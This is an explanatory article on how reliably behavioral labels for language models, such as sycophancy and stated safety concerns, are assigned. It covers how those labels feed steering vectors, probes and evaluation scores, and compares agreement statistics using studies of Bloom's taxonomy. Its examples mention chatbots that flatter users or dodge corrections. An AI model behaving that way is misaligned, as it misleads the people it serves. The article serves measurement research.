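# How reliable are the behavioral labels that define steering and evaluation targets?

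## Behavioral labels and how they become steering and evaluation targets

A behavioral label is a recorded judgment of whether, or how strongly, a text shows a named behavior or property. Researchers collect such labels for language model behaviors like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and power-seeking. They use the labeled examples to build tools that push a model toward or away from a behavior, which is called steering, and tests that estimate how often a model shows it. How far the labels can be trusted depends partly on their reliability, meaning how far repeated labeling of the same texts gives the same result. It also depends on whether the labels capture the behavior they name, since people can agree with each other and still be recording something else.

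A behavioral label is a measurement, though it can look like a fact found in the text. If two people count the words in a chatbot's reply and get different totals, at least one of them has miscounted. Labeling a reply as sycophantic requires more judgment. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot answers, "I see why you'd think so, it's the largest city." One rater (the person or model assigning the label) may read this as flattery that dodges the correction, while another may read it as tact. They see the same words but have to infer whether the reply is sycophantic. A property like this, which nobody can observe directly, is called a construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare evaluating generative AI to measuring ideology or democracy, which social scientists have worked on for more than fifty years. They point out that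 abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels against which to check a result. Machine-learning researchers often call their labels "ground truth", which is misleading when the labels measure constructs.

### From a construct to a label

The label "State Safety Concern" can illustrate how a behavioral label becomes a steering and evaluation target. It is one of 20 behaviors that Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) list in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*. They wanted to detect safety-related behaviors in the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. To build the list, they collected reasoning from four open models responding to harmful requests and studied a sample of it by hand and with AI assistance.

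At this stage the construct is little more than a name. A sentence that warns of toxic fumes seems to qualify, but it is less clear whether it still does in the middle of instructions for producing the fumes. The list has a separate entry, "Note Risk While Detailing Harm", so a rater needs to know where one behavior stops and the other starts. The definitions and rules for deciding this make up the codebook. Wallach and colleagues recommend that it include examples and counterexamples, and that researchers test it on a small batch first to find ambiguities. Their example is text that demeans social groups, a phrase that could cover almost anything until someone breaks it into patterns a rater can look for, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each such choice determines which meanings of the word count.

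Then raters apply the codebook. Wallach and colleagues note that the raters for demeaning text could be linguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. Chacón Menke and colleagues used a model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the rater and gave it the codebook as a prompt. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly the same on every run, but this repeatability is not evidence that a different rater would agree. The model could give each sentence up to three labels, so a sentence that describes a request as both dangerous and illegal could be labeled as both a safety concern and a legal one. The model gave the label "State Safety Concern" to 5,287 of the 52,473 sentences, or about one in ten.

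When one rater labels an item, that rater's judgment becomes the label. When several do, researchers must combine their judgments into one value by majority vote, averaging, or discussion. In *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*, two raters separately sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they demand, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed, occasionally with a third rater. Their disagreements centered on questions that ask students to apply knowledge. The three eventually adopted a rule that such a question counts as higher-order if it takes two or more cognitive steps to solve, and that finding information in a long word problem does not count as a step. The codebook was therefore still changing during labeling, which is common but not visible in the final labels. Majority voting also hides how much raters disagreed,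 since a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote can both produce the label "positive".

### Steering vectors, probes and evaluation scores

Researchers put the resulting values to three uses, and the most direct of them is the steering vector. While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. To build a steering vector, researchers run the labeled texts through the model, record the activations at one layer, average them separately for the positive and the negative texts, and subtract:

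v = mean(activations labeled positive) − mean(activations labeled negative)

While the model generates new text, they add this vector to its current activation h, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward the behavior and a negative α pushes it away. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 and −1 as the typical settings, and values between them have milder effects.

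Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two positive texts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and two negative texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). Then v = (4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2). An activation of (2, 2) becomes (5, 0) with α = 1 and (−1, 4) with α = −1. The labels determine which average each text joins, and nothing else in the formula depends on the behavior. If the positive texts are also longer or more formal than the negative ones, that difference goes into v as well.

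Researchers try to limit this by working with pairs. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which each item has one prompt and two answers. For honesty, the prompt might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" matching the behavior and "No" not matching it. Because both answers follow the same prompt, much of what is specific to the prompt cancels in the subtraction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same construction and averages the differences within pairs, which is equivalent to subtracting the two means. The label here is an answer key, and somebody had to decide which answer shows the behavior.

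Natural text rarely comes in pairs. Chacón Menke and colleagues averaged the activations over each sentence and compared all sentences that carried a label with all that did not. They then added the vector for the chosen behavior at the model's middle layers, usually with α between 1 and 2. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the mean of the entire dataset, positives included, instead of the negative mean. If a share p of the items is positive, the overall mean is p times the positive mean plus (1 − p) times the negative mean, so subtracting it from the positive mean leaves (1 − p)v, a shorter vector in the same direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) surveys several more elaborate methods, including one that uses the first principal component of the differences (their main axis of variation)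 instead of their average. These methods still start from contrasting examples that someone has sorted.

A probe runs in the other direction. Where a steering vector changes the activations, a probe reads them: it is a simple classifier trained to predict the label from the activations. For a yes-or-no label the usual form is

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability of a positive label. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions match the recorded labels as closely as possible. A probe with high accuracy therefore predicts what the rater recorded, but whether it also detects the behavior depends on how accurately the rater labeled it. Probes and steering vectors overlap in practice. One method in the survey trains probes on true and false answers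 to find the parts of a model that best separate them, then steers only those parts. Chacón Menke and colleagues used their steering vectors as detectors by checking how closely a model's activations lined up with them.

The third use needs no access to activations. An evaluation score is the share of a model's outputs that raters label positive:

score = number of outputs labeled positive ÷ number of outputs

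If 12 of 100 replies are labeled sycophantic, the score is 12%. Often the label starts as a grade, and someone has to choose a cutoff. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for automated evaluations in which one model stages a conversation with the model under test and another grades the transcript from 1 to 10 for how much of the behavior it shows. (The tool is unrelated to the taxonomy of the same name described below.) The headline figure, the elicitation rate, is the proportion of conversations that score 7 or more, so a conversation graded 6 counts the same as one graded 1. A slightly stricter rater who gives 6s in place of 7s could lower the rate substantially while hardly changing the average grade. The tool can report the average as well.

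### When the target and the test share their labels

To test whether a steering vector works, researchers measure the behavior before and after steering, very often with the same set of labels that produced the vector. Anderson and colleagues build each vector from 800 pairs of a 1,000-pair dataset and test it on the other 200. Braun and colleagues also hold out part of each dataset, and they measure success by how much steering raises the model's preference for the answer labeled as matching the behavior. Chacón Menke and colleagues chose which layers to steer by how well their vectors separated held-out sentences, which were labeled by the same model rater as the sentences used to build the vectors.

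Testing on held-out data protects against a vector that overfits particular training examples, but not against a labeling mistake that runs through the whole dataset. If a rater marks a reply as sycophantic whenever it opens with a compliment, the vector built from these labels will point at least partly toward compliments. Steering with it will make the model produce more compliments, and an evaluation based on the held-out labels will count each one as sycophancy. The experiment will look like a success, and better steering will raise the score further, even though the model may be no more likely than before to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

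A judgment from another source can expose the flaw. Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand to compare with their model raters' judgments, and Chacón Menke and colleagues compared their sentence labels with harmfulness scores that a different model had given to the final answers. The value of such a comparison depends on how independent the second judgment is, because a person who works from the same faulty codebook will tend to repeat its mistake.

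### Bloom's taxonomy as a comparison

Education researchers were labeling an unobservable property of short texts long before anyone steered a language model. In the late 1940s Benjamin Bloom, an examinations official at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to be able to share test questions, which required a common way to describe what each question tested. He brought together a group of specialists, who published a six-level scheme in 1956. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), written by a member of that group, describes the 2001 revision, whose levels run from Remember to Create. The levels represent a construct called cognitive complexity, the kind of thinking a task demands. The questions below, all about osmosis (the movement of water across a membrane), follow the pattern of the Blooming Biology Tool, a codebook for exam questions published in *Biology in Bloom*.

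| Level | What the task demands | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Retrieving knowledge from memory | Which of these is the definition of osmosis? |
| Understand | Working out the meaning of material | Describe osmosis in your own words to someone who has never studied biology. |
| Apply | Using a procedure or idea in a given situation | A red blood cell moves from blood into pure water. Predict what happens to its volume. |
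| Analyze | Breaking material into parts and seeing how they relate | This graph shows the weight of potato slices in four salt solutions over time. What can you infer about the salt inside the potato? |
| Evaluate | Judging against criteria | A student used one slice per solution. How well does this design support the student's conclusion? |
| Create | Putting elements together into something new | Design an experiment to test whether a drug changes how fast water enters a cell. |

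These examples were chosen because they are easy to classify. "Explain why a red blood cell bursts in pure water" is harder. One careful rater labels it Understand, since Krathwohl lists explaining among the processes at that level. Another labels it Apply, because the student has to apply a general principle to a particular cell, much as in the table. Neither has misread the question. *Biology in Bloom* notes that even an analysis question needs only recall once students have heard the answer, so both labels may be wrong if the lecturer worked through this case in class. The rater can't tell from the question's text whether that happened.

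The verb in an exam item is a weak guide to the item's cognitive level. *Understanding Depth of Knowledge and Cognitive Complexity*, a guide to classifying exam items, lists "explain" among the typical science verbs for three of the six original levels and says the right level depends on what there is to explain. Krathwohl accepts that the levels overlap, so some explaining is more complex than carrying out a routine procedure, which counts as Apply. He also classifies a Minnesota school standard, which asks students to write compositions that analyze patterns of ideas, as both Analyze and Create. A rater who may record only one level needs a rule for choosing between them. The Blooming Biology Tool assigns each question the highest level that its solution requires, which would make the standard Create. Under a different codebook's rule, the standard could get a different label even if raters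 interpreted it the same way.

Bloom's taxonomy is a useful comparison because it has been in use for so long. Schools have used it widely since the 1960s, and Krathwohl lists classifying objectives and test items among its most frequent uses. Trained raters have therefore had decades of practice with published definitions, and researchers have measured their agreement with statistics that correct for chance. Few of the behaviors that alignment researchers label have received similar attention. The comparison is inexact because a Bloom label describes what a question requires of a student, while a label such as "State Safety Concern" describes what a model has written. But Bloom labels have now become steering targets too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) steered a language model toward Create with vectors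 built from these labels, and measured the size of the shift with a probe trained on the same labels.

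## Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers usually check labels by having two raters label the same items without seeing each other's answers. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two labels match. If two raters label 100 chatbot replies as sycophantic or not and match on 80, percent agreement is 80%. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have matched by chance. In *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023), Vach and Gerke consider raters whose labels are statistically independent, so that they match only by chance. Such raters will match on 50% of items if both say yes half the time, and on 82% if both say yes 90% of the time.

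### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. To find p_e, take each category, multiply the share of items that rater A put in it by the share that rater B put in it, and add up the products. For yes-or-no labels this is

p_e = A's share of yes × B's share of yes + A's share of no × B's share of no

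The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Suppose both raters say yes to 40 of the 100 replies, both say no to another 40, and each rater alone says yes to 10 of the remaining 20. Each rater has said yes to 50 replies, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as chance predicts, and negative when they match less often than that. It suits two raters who both label every item, using categories with no natural order.

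### More raters, ordered labels and numerical scores

Many datasets have more than two raters, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for them in 1971. It starts from the share of pairs of raters who agree on an item. If n raters label item i, and n_ij of them choose category j, this share is

P_i = [sum over categories of n_ij × (n_ij − 1)] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

With five raters, a 5–0 vote gives an item agreement score, P_i, of 1.0, and a 3–2 vote gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ 20 = 0.40, so Fleiss's kappa keeps a difference that majority voting discards. The average of P_i over all items replaces the observed agreement, p_o. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, p_e, Fleiss pooled the labels of all raters, squared each category's share and summed the results. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traces this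 pooling to Scott's pi, an older statistic for two raters, so Fleiss's kappa does not exactly extend Cohen's kappa to more raters. Fleiss's kappa suits unordered categories and requires the same number of ratings for every item.

Other labels are ordered, like Bloom's six levels, and then some disagreements are worse than others. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalyzed a study in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the records of 149 Winnipeg patients. Each classified the patients as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients (43%) and neighboring classes for another 64. Cohen's formula gives a kappa of 0.21 for these counts, because it treats "certain" against "probable" as just as bad as "certain" against "doubtful". Weighted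 kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

Linear weights count a disagreement in proportion to the number of steps between the two classes, which raises the neurologists' kappa to 0.38. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, which raises it to 0.52. All three figures come from the same two doctors' ratings, so a weighted kappa means little unless the study also reports its weights.

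Krippendorff's alpha covers most of these cases with one formula:

α = 1 − (D_o ÷ D_e)

D_o is the observed disagreement between raters and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, both measured with a distance that suits the data. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes it as the standard measure for that reason. With two raters and no missing labels, alpha barely differs from kappa, and it is 0.602 for the 40–40 example above. The choice of distance matters more. In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), four observers judge 12 items on a five-value scale, with 7 of the 48 judgments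 missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

For numerical scores, psychologists and medical researchers more often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to differences between raters or random error:

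ICC = variance between items ÷ total variance

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, lists six common versions. They differ in whether each item has its own raters, whether the raters are treated as a sample from a larger population, and whether the figure describes one rater's score or an average.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as the next subsection explains. The table shows when each statistic is suitable.

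| Statistic | Raters | Kind of label | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or pairs from a larger group | Unordered categories | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories | Falls when one category dominates |
| Fleiss's kappa | Three or more | Unordered categories | Needs equal numbers of ratings per item, and also falls when one category dominates |
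| Weighted kappa | Two | Ordered categories | Depends on the weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any, including incomplete data | Depends on the distance chosen |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Unordered categories (a version called AC2 handles ordered ones) | Can be high when raters label independently |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores | Depends on the version |

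### Why 80% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.05

Suppose the two raters now label 100 replies from a model that flatters its users nearly all the time. They again agree on 80 replies, but this time both answer yes for almost all of them.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 78 |
| Both say no | 40 | 2 |
| Only rater A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B says yes | 10 | 10 |
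| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the lopsided set each rater says yes to 88 replies, so p_e is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.7888 and kappa is 0.0112 ÷ 0.2112, or about 0.05. Kappa is this low despite 80% agreement because knowing one rater's label barely helps you predict the other's. Learning that rater A said yes raises the chance that B did too from 50% to 80% in the balanced set, but only from 88% to 89% (78 in 88) in the lopsided set. Of the 12 replies that rater A called not sycophantic, B agreed on two.

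Gwet thinks kappa overestimates chance in such cases. Cohen's p_e describes raters who label every item independently of each other, whereas Gwet assumes that a rater knows the answer for most items and guesses only on the hard ones. If at least one rater guesses between two options, the two will agree half the time. It remains to estimate how often anyone guesses, and nobody can observe this directly. Gwet reasons that guessing would push the labels toward an even split, and takes 4p(1 − p) as the estimate, where p is the average share of yes labels. Chance agreement is half of that:

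p_e = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.88, guessing affects an estimated 42% of the items and produces agreement on half of those, or 21% of all items. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.75. With an even split, the formula implies that every item involved a guess by at least one rater, which is hard to believe when the raters agreed on 80% of them.

Gwet also shows that kappa changes with the mix of items even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. If two raters each label 95% of items correctly, whether or not the behavior is present, and make mistakes independently, they will agree on 90.5% of items however common the behavior is. But by Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when 50% of items show the behavior, 0.61 when 10% do, and 0.45 when 5% do. This drop is a serious fault if kappa is meant to grade the raters, but it makes sense if kappa is meant to grade the labels. When only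 5% of items show the behavior, each rater correctly marks 4.75% of all items as positive and wrongly marks another 4.75%, so half of the positive labels are mistakes.

Vach and Gerke object to AC1 on related grounds. The quantity 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is in fact the chance that two independent raters disagree. AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes more common, even though accidental matches also become more likely. The raters who say yes to 90% of items at random, and match on 82%, would have an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0. Vach and Gerke also describe two raters who each say yes to 90 of 100 items and never agree on a no. Their 80% agreement is the lowest possible at those yes rates, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

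In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared seven agreement statistics with true reliability. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, a task where the researchers knew every right answer and could work out how many matches came from guessing. The researchers assembled these judgments into 384 rating sessions of 100 items each. Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, with a squared correlation of 0.84, followed by AC1 with 0.72. Kappa, alpha and Scott's pi each had a squared correlation of 0.31. In sessions where 99% of items belonged to a single category, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

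This is good evidence that kappa is a poor guide to how often raters guess, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability as percent agreement minus the matches due to guessing, which is close to Gwet's idea of chance and favors percent agreement. Vach and Gerke objected similarly to Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because the "true" value in that comparison came from the same model as AC1. Defenders of kappa and alpha can also reply that a sample with almost no negative cases provides little information about whether raters can recognize one. In the lopsided set, the only evidence of this comes from the 22 replies that at least one rater called not sycophantic.

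For behavioral labels, a low kappa is usually more informative than a high AC1, because alignment researchers often look for rare behaviors and need the positive labels to pick out the right items. AC1 can be high even when raters almost never agree on which items those are. But a kappa near zero can result from either careless raters or a sample too one-sided to test them, so it isn't enough reason to discard the codebook. The four counts in the table give more information than either coefficient. If they are as uneven as 78 and 2, the remedy is to have the raters label more items from the rare category.

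Kappa's second oddity is that it can be higher when raters use the categories at different rates. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of agreement among three raters on spinal scans, describes both oddities. Suppose that all 20 disagreements in the lopsided set go the same way, with rater A saying yes and B saying no. Kappa then rises from 0.05 to 0.13, even though A is now consistently more lenient than B. Fleiss's kappa and alpha do not change, because they pool the raters' labels.

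### What counts as good agreement

Researchers commonly judge a coefficient by one of three sets of thresholds. Landis and Koch divided the range of kappa into six bands, and Fleiss, in a later textbook, used three. Krippendorff, in his textbook on content analysis (the systematic coding of texts), considers values below 0.667 too low to draw conclusions from. The same value can be rated very differently under these standards. In *MedTutor* (2026), a study of an AI system for teaching radiology, two radiologists rated the system's output, and their alpha for one model's textbook summaries was 0.661, just below Krippendorff's cutoff.

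| Standard | Bands | Verdict on 0.661 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Poor below 0; slight up to 0.20; fair up to 0.40; moderate up to 0.60; substantial up to 0.80; almost perfect above that | Substantial |
| Fleiss | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.75 fair to good; above 0.75 excellent | Fair to good |
| Krippendorff | Below 0.667 insufficient; 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only; 0.80 and above reliable | Insufficient |

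*MedTutor* describes the agreement as good. The agreement also meets the minimum in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook that gives 0.6 as the level researchers generally find acceptable and 0.8 as strong.

None of these cut-offs comes from a study of how much disagreement an analysis can tolerate. Landis and Koch introduced theirs to help discuss the two neurologists, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" in the same paragraph. Fleiss cited them and offered simpler bands as suitable for most purposes. Krippendorff's standard has slightly more support, from a 1980 remark that in content analysis, correlations between coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. That is a reason to worry about weak labels in a correlational study of texts, but it doesn't show that 0.8 is the right cut-off for an evaluation score or a probe.

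The bands are also narrow compared with the uncertainty in most estimates. For the balanced set of 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.60 is roughly 0.44 to 0.76, so agreement could be moderate or substantial. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases for a valid test, depending on how many levels the scale has. Samples of that size can show whether agreement is better than chance, which is much easier than placing it in the right band.

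Switching statistics can also change how agreement is classified. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders, reports that one pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for schizoid personality disorder. The study classifies these values as "moderate" and "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. Vach and Gerke reject this use of the scale because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa, and AC1 is nearly always higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a guide for radiologists, also advises against applying the scale to AC1.

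### Reporting agreement for AI data

According to *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), researchers who work on language often use agreement statistics to validate their datasets, while those in computer vision have tended to treat a single set of labels as correct, partly because repeated labels are expensive. James cites a review of 591 language datasets in which researchers often reported a kappa-type coefficient without considering how uneven the categories were, how large the sample was or how expert the raters were. James recommends that researchers publish a confidence interval, describe how they assigned raters to items, state how common each label is, and analyze where raters disagree. For subjective tasks, James also mentions a proposal to drop fixed thresholds and instead compare a dataset's agreement with that of a replication.

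*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) comes close to this standard. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored how thoroughly AI developers and outside groups had evaluated the social effects of models. Two of them independently scored each of 390 items, and the study reports an alpha for ordered labels of 0.75 for documents published at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. It also reports that the pairs gave identical scores on 85.4% of items, were within one point of each other on 96.2%, and chose opposite ends of the scale on two items. Most disagreements were therefore small, which an alpha of 0.75 would not show by itself.

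*MedTutor* shows what is lost without such a breakdown. The radiologists' alpha for the system's multiple-choice questions was 0.048, which the study takes as a sign that the raters needed more detailed guidelines. That may be right, but alpha could also be this low if both radiologists gave nearly every question the same high mark and differed by one point on a few. In that case, better guidelines would not raise it much.

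### Consistency over time, correlation and agreement

The figures so far compare different raters. Researchers can also have one rater label the same items again after an interval, which measures whether that person applies the codebook consistently. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, a study of a form for describing stories of recovery from mental illness, reports both kinds of agreement. Each rater judged the storyteller's age consistently, but different raters judged it differently. When raters coded age a second time, they matched their own earlier answers 94.4% of the time on average, but agreement between different raters was only 56.3%.

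In the same study, when raters judged whether the storyteller had a visual difficulty, they matched their earlier answers 98.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one of the two sets of labels contains only one category, however many items match. If both sets contain only that category, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Consistency over time matters for model raters too, since they may grade the same text differently on different runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, treating a model's repeated runs as separate raters. A high alpha suggests that the model's grades vary little between runs, but it doesn't show whether another rater would agree with them.

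A high correlation between raters also doesn't mean that they agree. Suppose two raters grade five transcripts from 1 to 10 for how much of a behavior they show. Rater A gives 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and rater B gives 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their correlation is 1.0 because B's grade is always A's plus two, but they never give the same grade. With a cutoff of 7, like the one Gupta and colleagues use for their elicitation rate, A finds the behavior in one transcript and B finds it in three. The version of the ICC that measures consistency is also 1.0, while the version that measures absolute agreement is 0.56. A high correlation is enough if the grades will only be used to rank models against each other, but not if someone will compare the resulting rate with a fixed limit or with a rate based on another rater's grades.

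### The gain from averaging raters

When single raters are unreliable, researchers can average several of them. Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 the formula that predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores and k is the number of raters, the reliability of the average is

r_k = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

For r = 0.40 and five raters, this gives 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.77. Reliability rises because each score combines the item's true value with the rater's error, and independent errors partly cancel when averaged. A reliability of 0.40 means that true differences between items make up 40% of the variance and errors the other 60%. Averaging five scores leaves the true variance at 0.40 but cuts the error variance to a fifth, 0.60 ÷ 5 = 0.12. True differences then make up 0.40 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.77, of the variance.

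Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before. Starting from 0.40, a second rater raises it to 0.57 and a third to 0.67. Six raters reach 0.80 and ten reach 0.87. The formula applies to averaged scores, but majority votes benefit in a similar way. If five independent raters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, their majority vote will be right on about 94% of them.

A dataset that releases averaged scores should therefore report the reliability of the average, which James notes is often higher than single-rater figures suggest. It should also be clear whether a reported figure is for the average or for a single rater. The average of five raters can have an ICC of 0.77 even when the individual raters agree rather poorly, and anyone who reuses the codebook with one rater will get the less reliable labels.

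This all assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose that 40% of the variance in each rater's scores comes from true differences, 30% from a misreading that all the raters share, and 30% from individual slips. The raters will correlate at 0.70, because the shared misreading also makes their scores move together, and the formula will predict a reliability of 0.92 for five of them. Averaging their scores reduces the variance from individual slips from 0.30 to 0.06 but leaves the variance from the misreading at 0.30. True differences then make up 0.40 out of 0.76, or 53% of the variance in the averaged score, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise this only to 57%. Five people trained on the same flawed codebook could share a misreading in this way, and so could five copies of the same model.

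## How far trained people agree on cognitive complexity

Studies of agreement show that people can sometimes apply the levels of Bloom's taxonomy consistently, though the evidence for high agreement is weaker than it first looks. Critics sometimes claim otherwise, and Sugrue's *Problems with Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) called it impossible to get different people to apply the scheme consistently. Dempster and Kirby (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in assigning cognitive demand to Life Sciences examination questions*, point out that Sugrue gave no evidence for this, and that Bloom's own group had claimed high agreement in 1956 after discussing their classifications.

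### The published studies

Coleman (2017), in *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies*, found 21 studies that reported how consistently raters had applied Bloom's taxonomy or a similar scheme. Most reported moderate to high reliability. Coleman adds that many did not fully explain how reliability was calculated, and that studies with poor results are less likely to be published. The incomplete explanations are easier to see when the 21 studies are sorted by the statistic they used.

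| Measure of agreement between raters | Studies | Values for versions of Bloom's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | 9 | 0.12 to 0.95 |
| Correlation or Cronbach's alpha | 5 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| Percent agreement | 3 | 80% to 98% |
| Not stated or unclear | 4 | 0.88 to 0.98 |

The four studies that do not name the statistic they used all report values around 0.9. Cronbach's alpha has the same weakness as a correlation, because it estimates how closely one group's combined scores would correlate with another group's.

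Only the nine studies in the top row correct for chance. Two of them report values well above 0.6 between individual raters. In one, two raters labeled 282 messages from a mathematics discussion task and reached a kappa of 0.95. In the other, panels of professors and graduate students classified 80 physics textbook questions with a different taxonomy, and kappas between pairs ranged from 0.70 to 0.85. A third study reports kappas of 0.7 and 0.8, but these compare each rater with the level the two raters later agreed on, and people tend to match a label they helped to choose. In the remaining six studies, no pair or panel of raters exceeded 0.60. People can agree closely on these codes, but the usual chance-corrected result is moderate or lower.

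### Low agreement after training

Dempster and Kirby's study is the clearest case of careful training that did not produce high agreement. Four raters (a university academic, a subject adviser and two experienced teachers) evaluated South Africa's school-leaving exams in life sciences. They used a four-level version of the revised taxonomy that combined Analyze, Evaluate and Create. They first worked through three old exam papers together until they agreed on every question. Each then rated nine more papers alone, and they met again to discuss the questions they disagreed on. After this training, they independently rated the 244 items in the table.

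| Exam paper (2014) | Items | All four raters agree | Average agreement between pairs | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools, paper 1 | 59 | 19% | 49% | 0.33 |
| Independent schools, paper 2 | 52 | 42% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Public schools, paper 1 | 68 | 35% | 63% | 0.53 |
| Public schools, paper 2 | 65 | 34% | 58% | 0.46 |

All four raters agreed on about a third of the items. Fleiss's kappa, which is easier to compare with other studies, was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the same ratings. The disagreements also affected exam totals. On the first exam paper, one rater classified 11 of the 59 items as recall (19%) and another classified 26 (44%). Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since all four said they consulted the descriptions of the levels all or most of the time. They also said they were not particularly confident in their answers.

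Karpen and Welch (2016), in *Assessing the Inter-Rater Reliability and Accuracy of Pharmacy Faculty's Bloom's Taxonomy Classifications*, found even lower agreement on questions that should have been easy. They gave 21 pharmacy faculty members six questions from a website for teachers, each written to illustrate one level of the taxonomy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, and only 46% of the classifications were correct. Coleman finds this particularly concerning but warns against reading too much into six questions. One or two poorly chosen questions could have lowered the figure considerably, and adding raters does not make up for so few questions.

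Coleman also asks whether using 21 raters lowered the agreement. A larger group would not by itself lower alpha, which reflects how often pairs of raters match, but it does make unanimity rarer. If each rater independently gives a question its usual label 90% of the time, two raters will both do so 81% of the time, four raters 66%, and 21 raters only 11%. A group of 21 is also more likely to include people with little practice than a pair of researchers who have worked on the codebook together.

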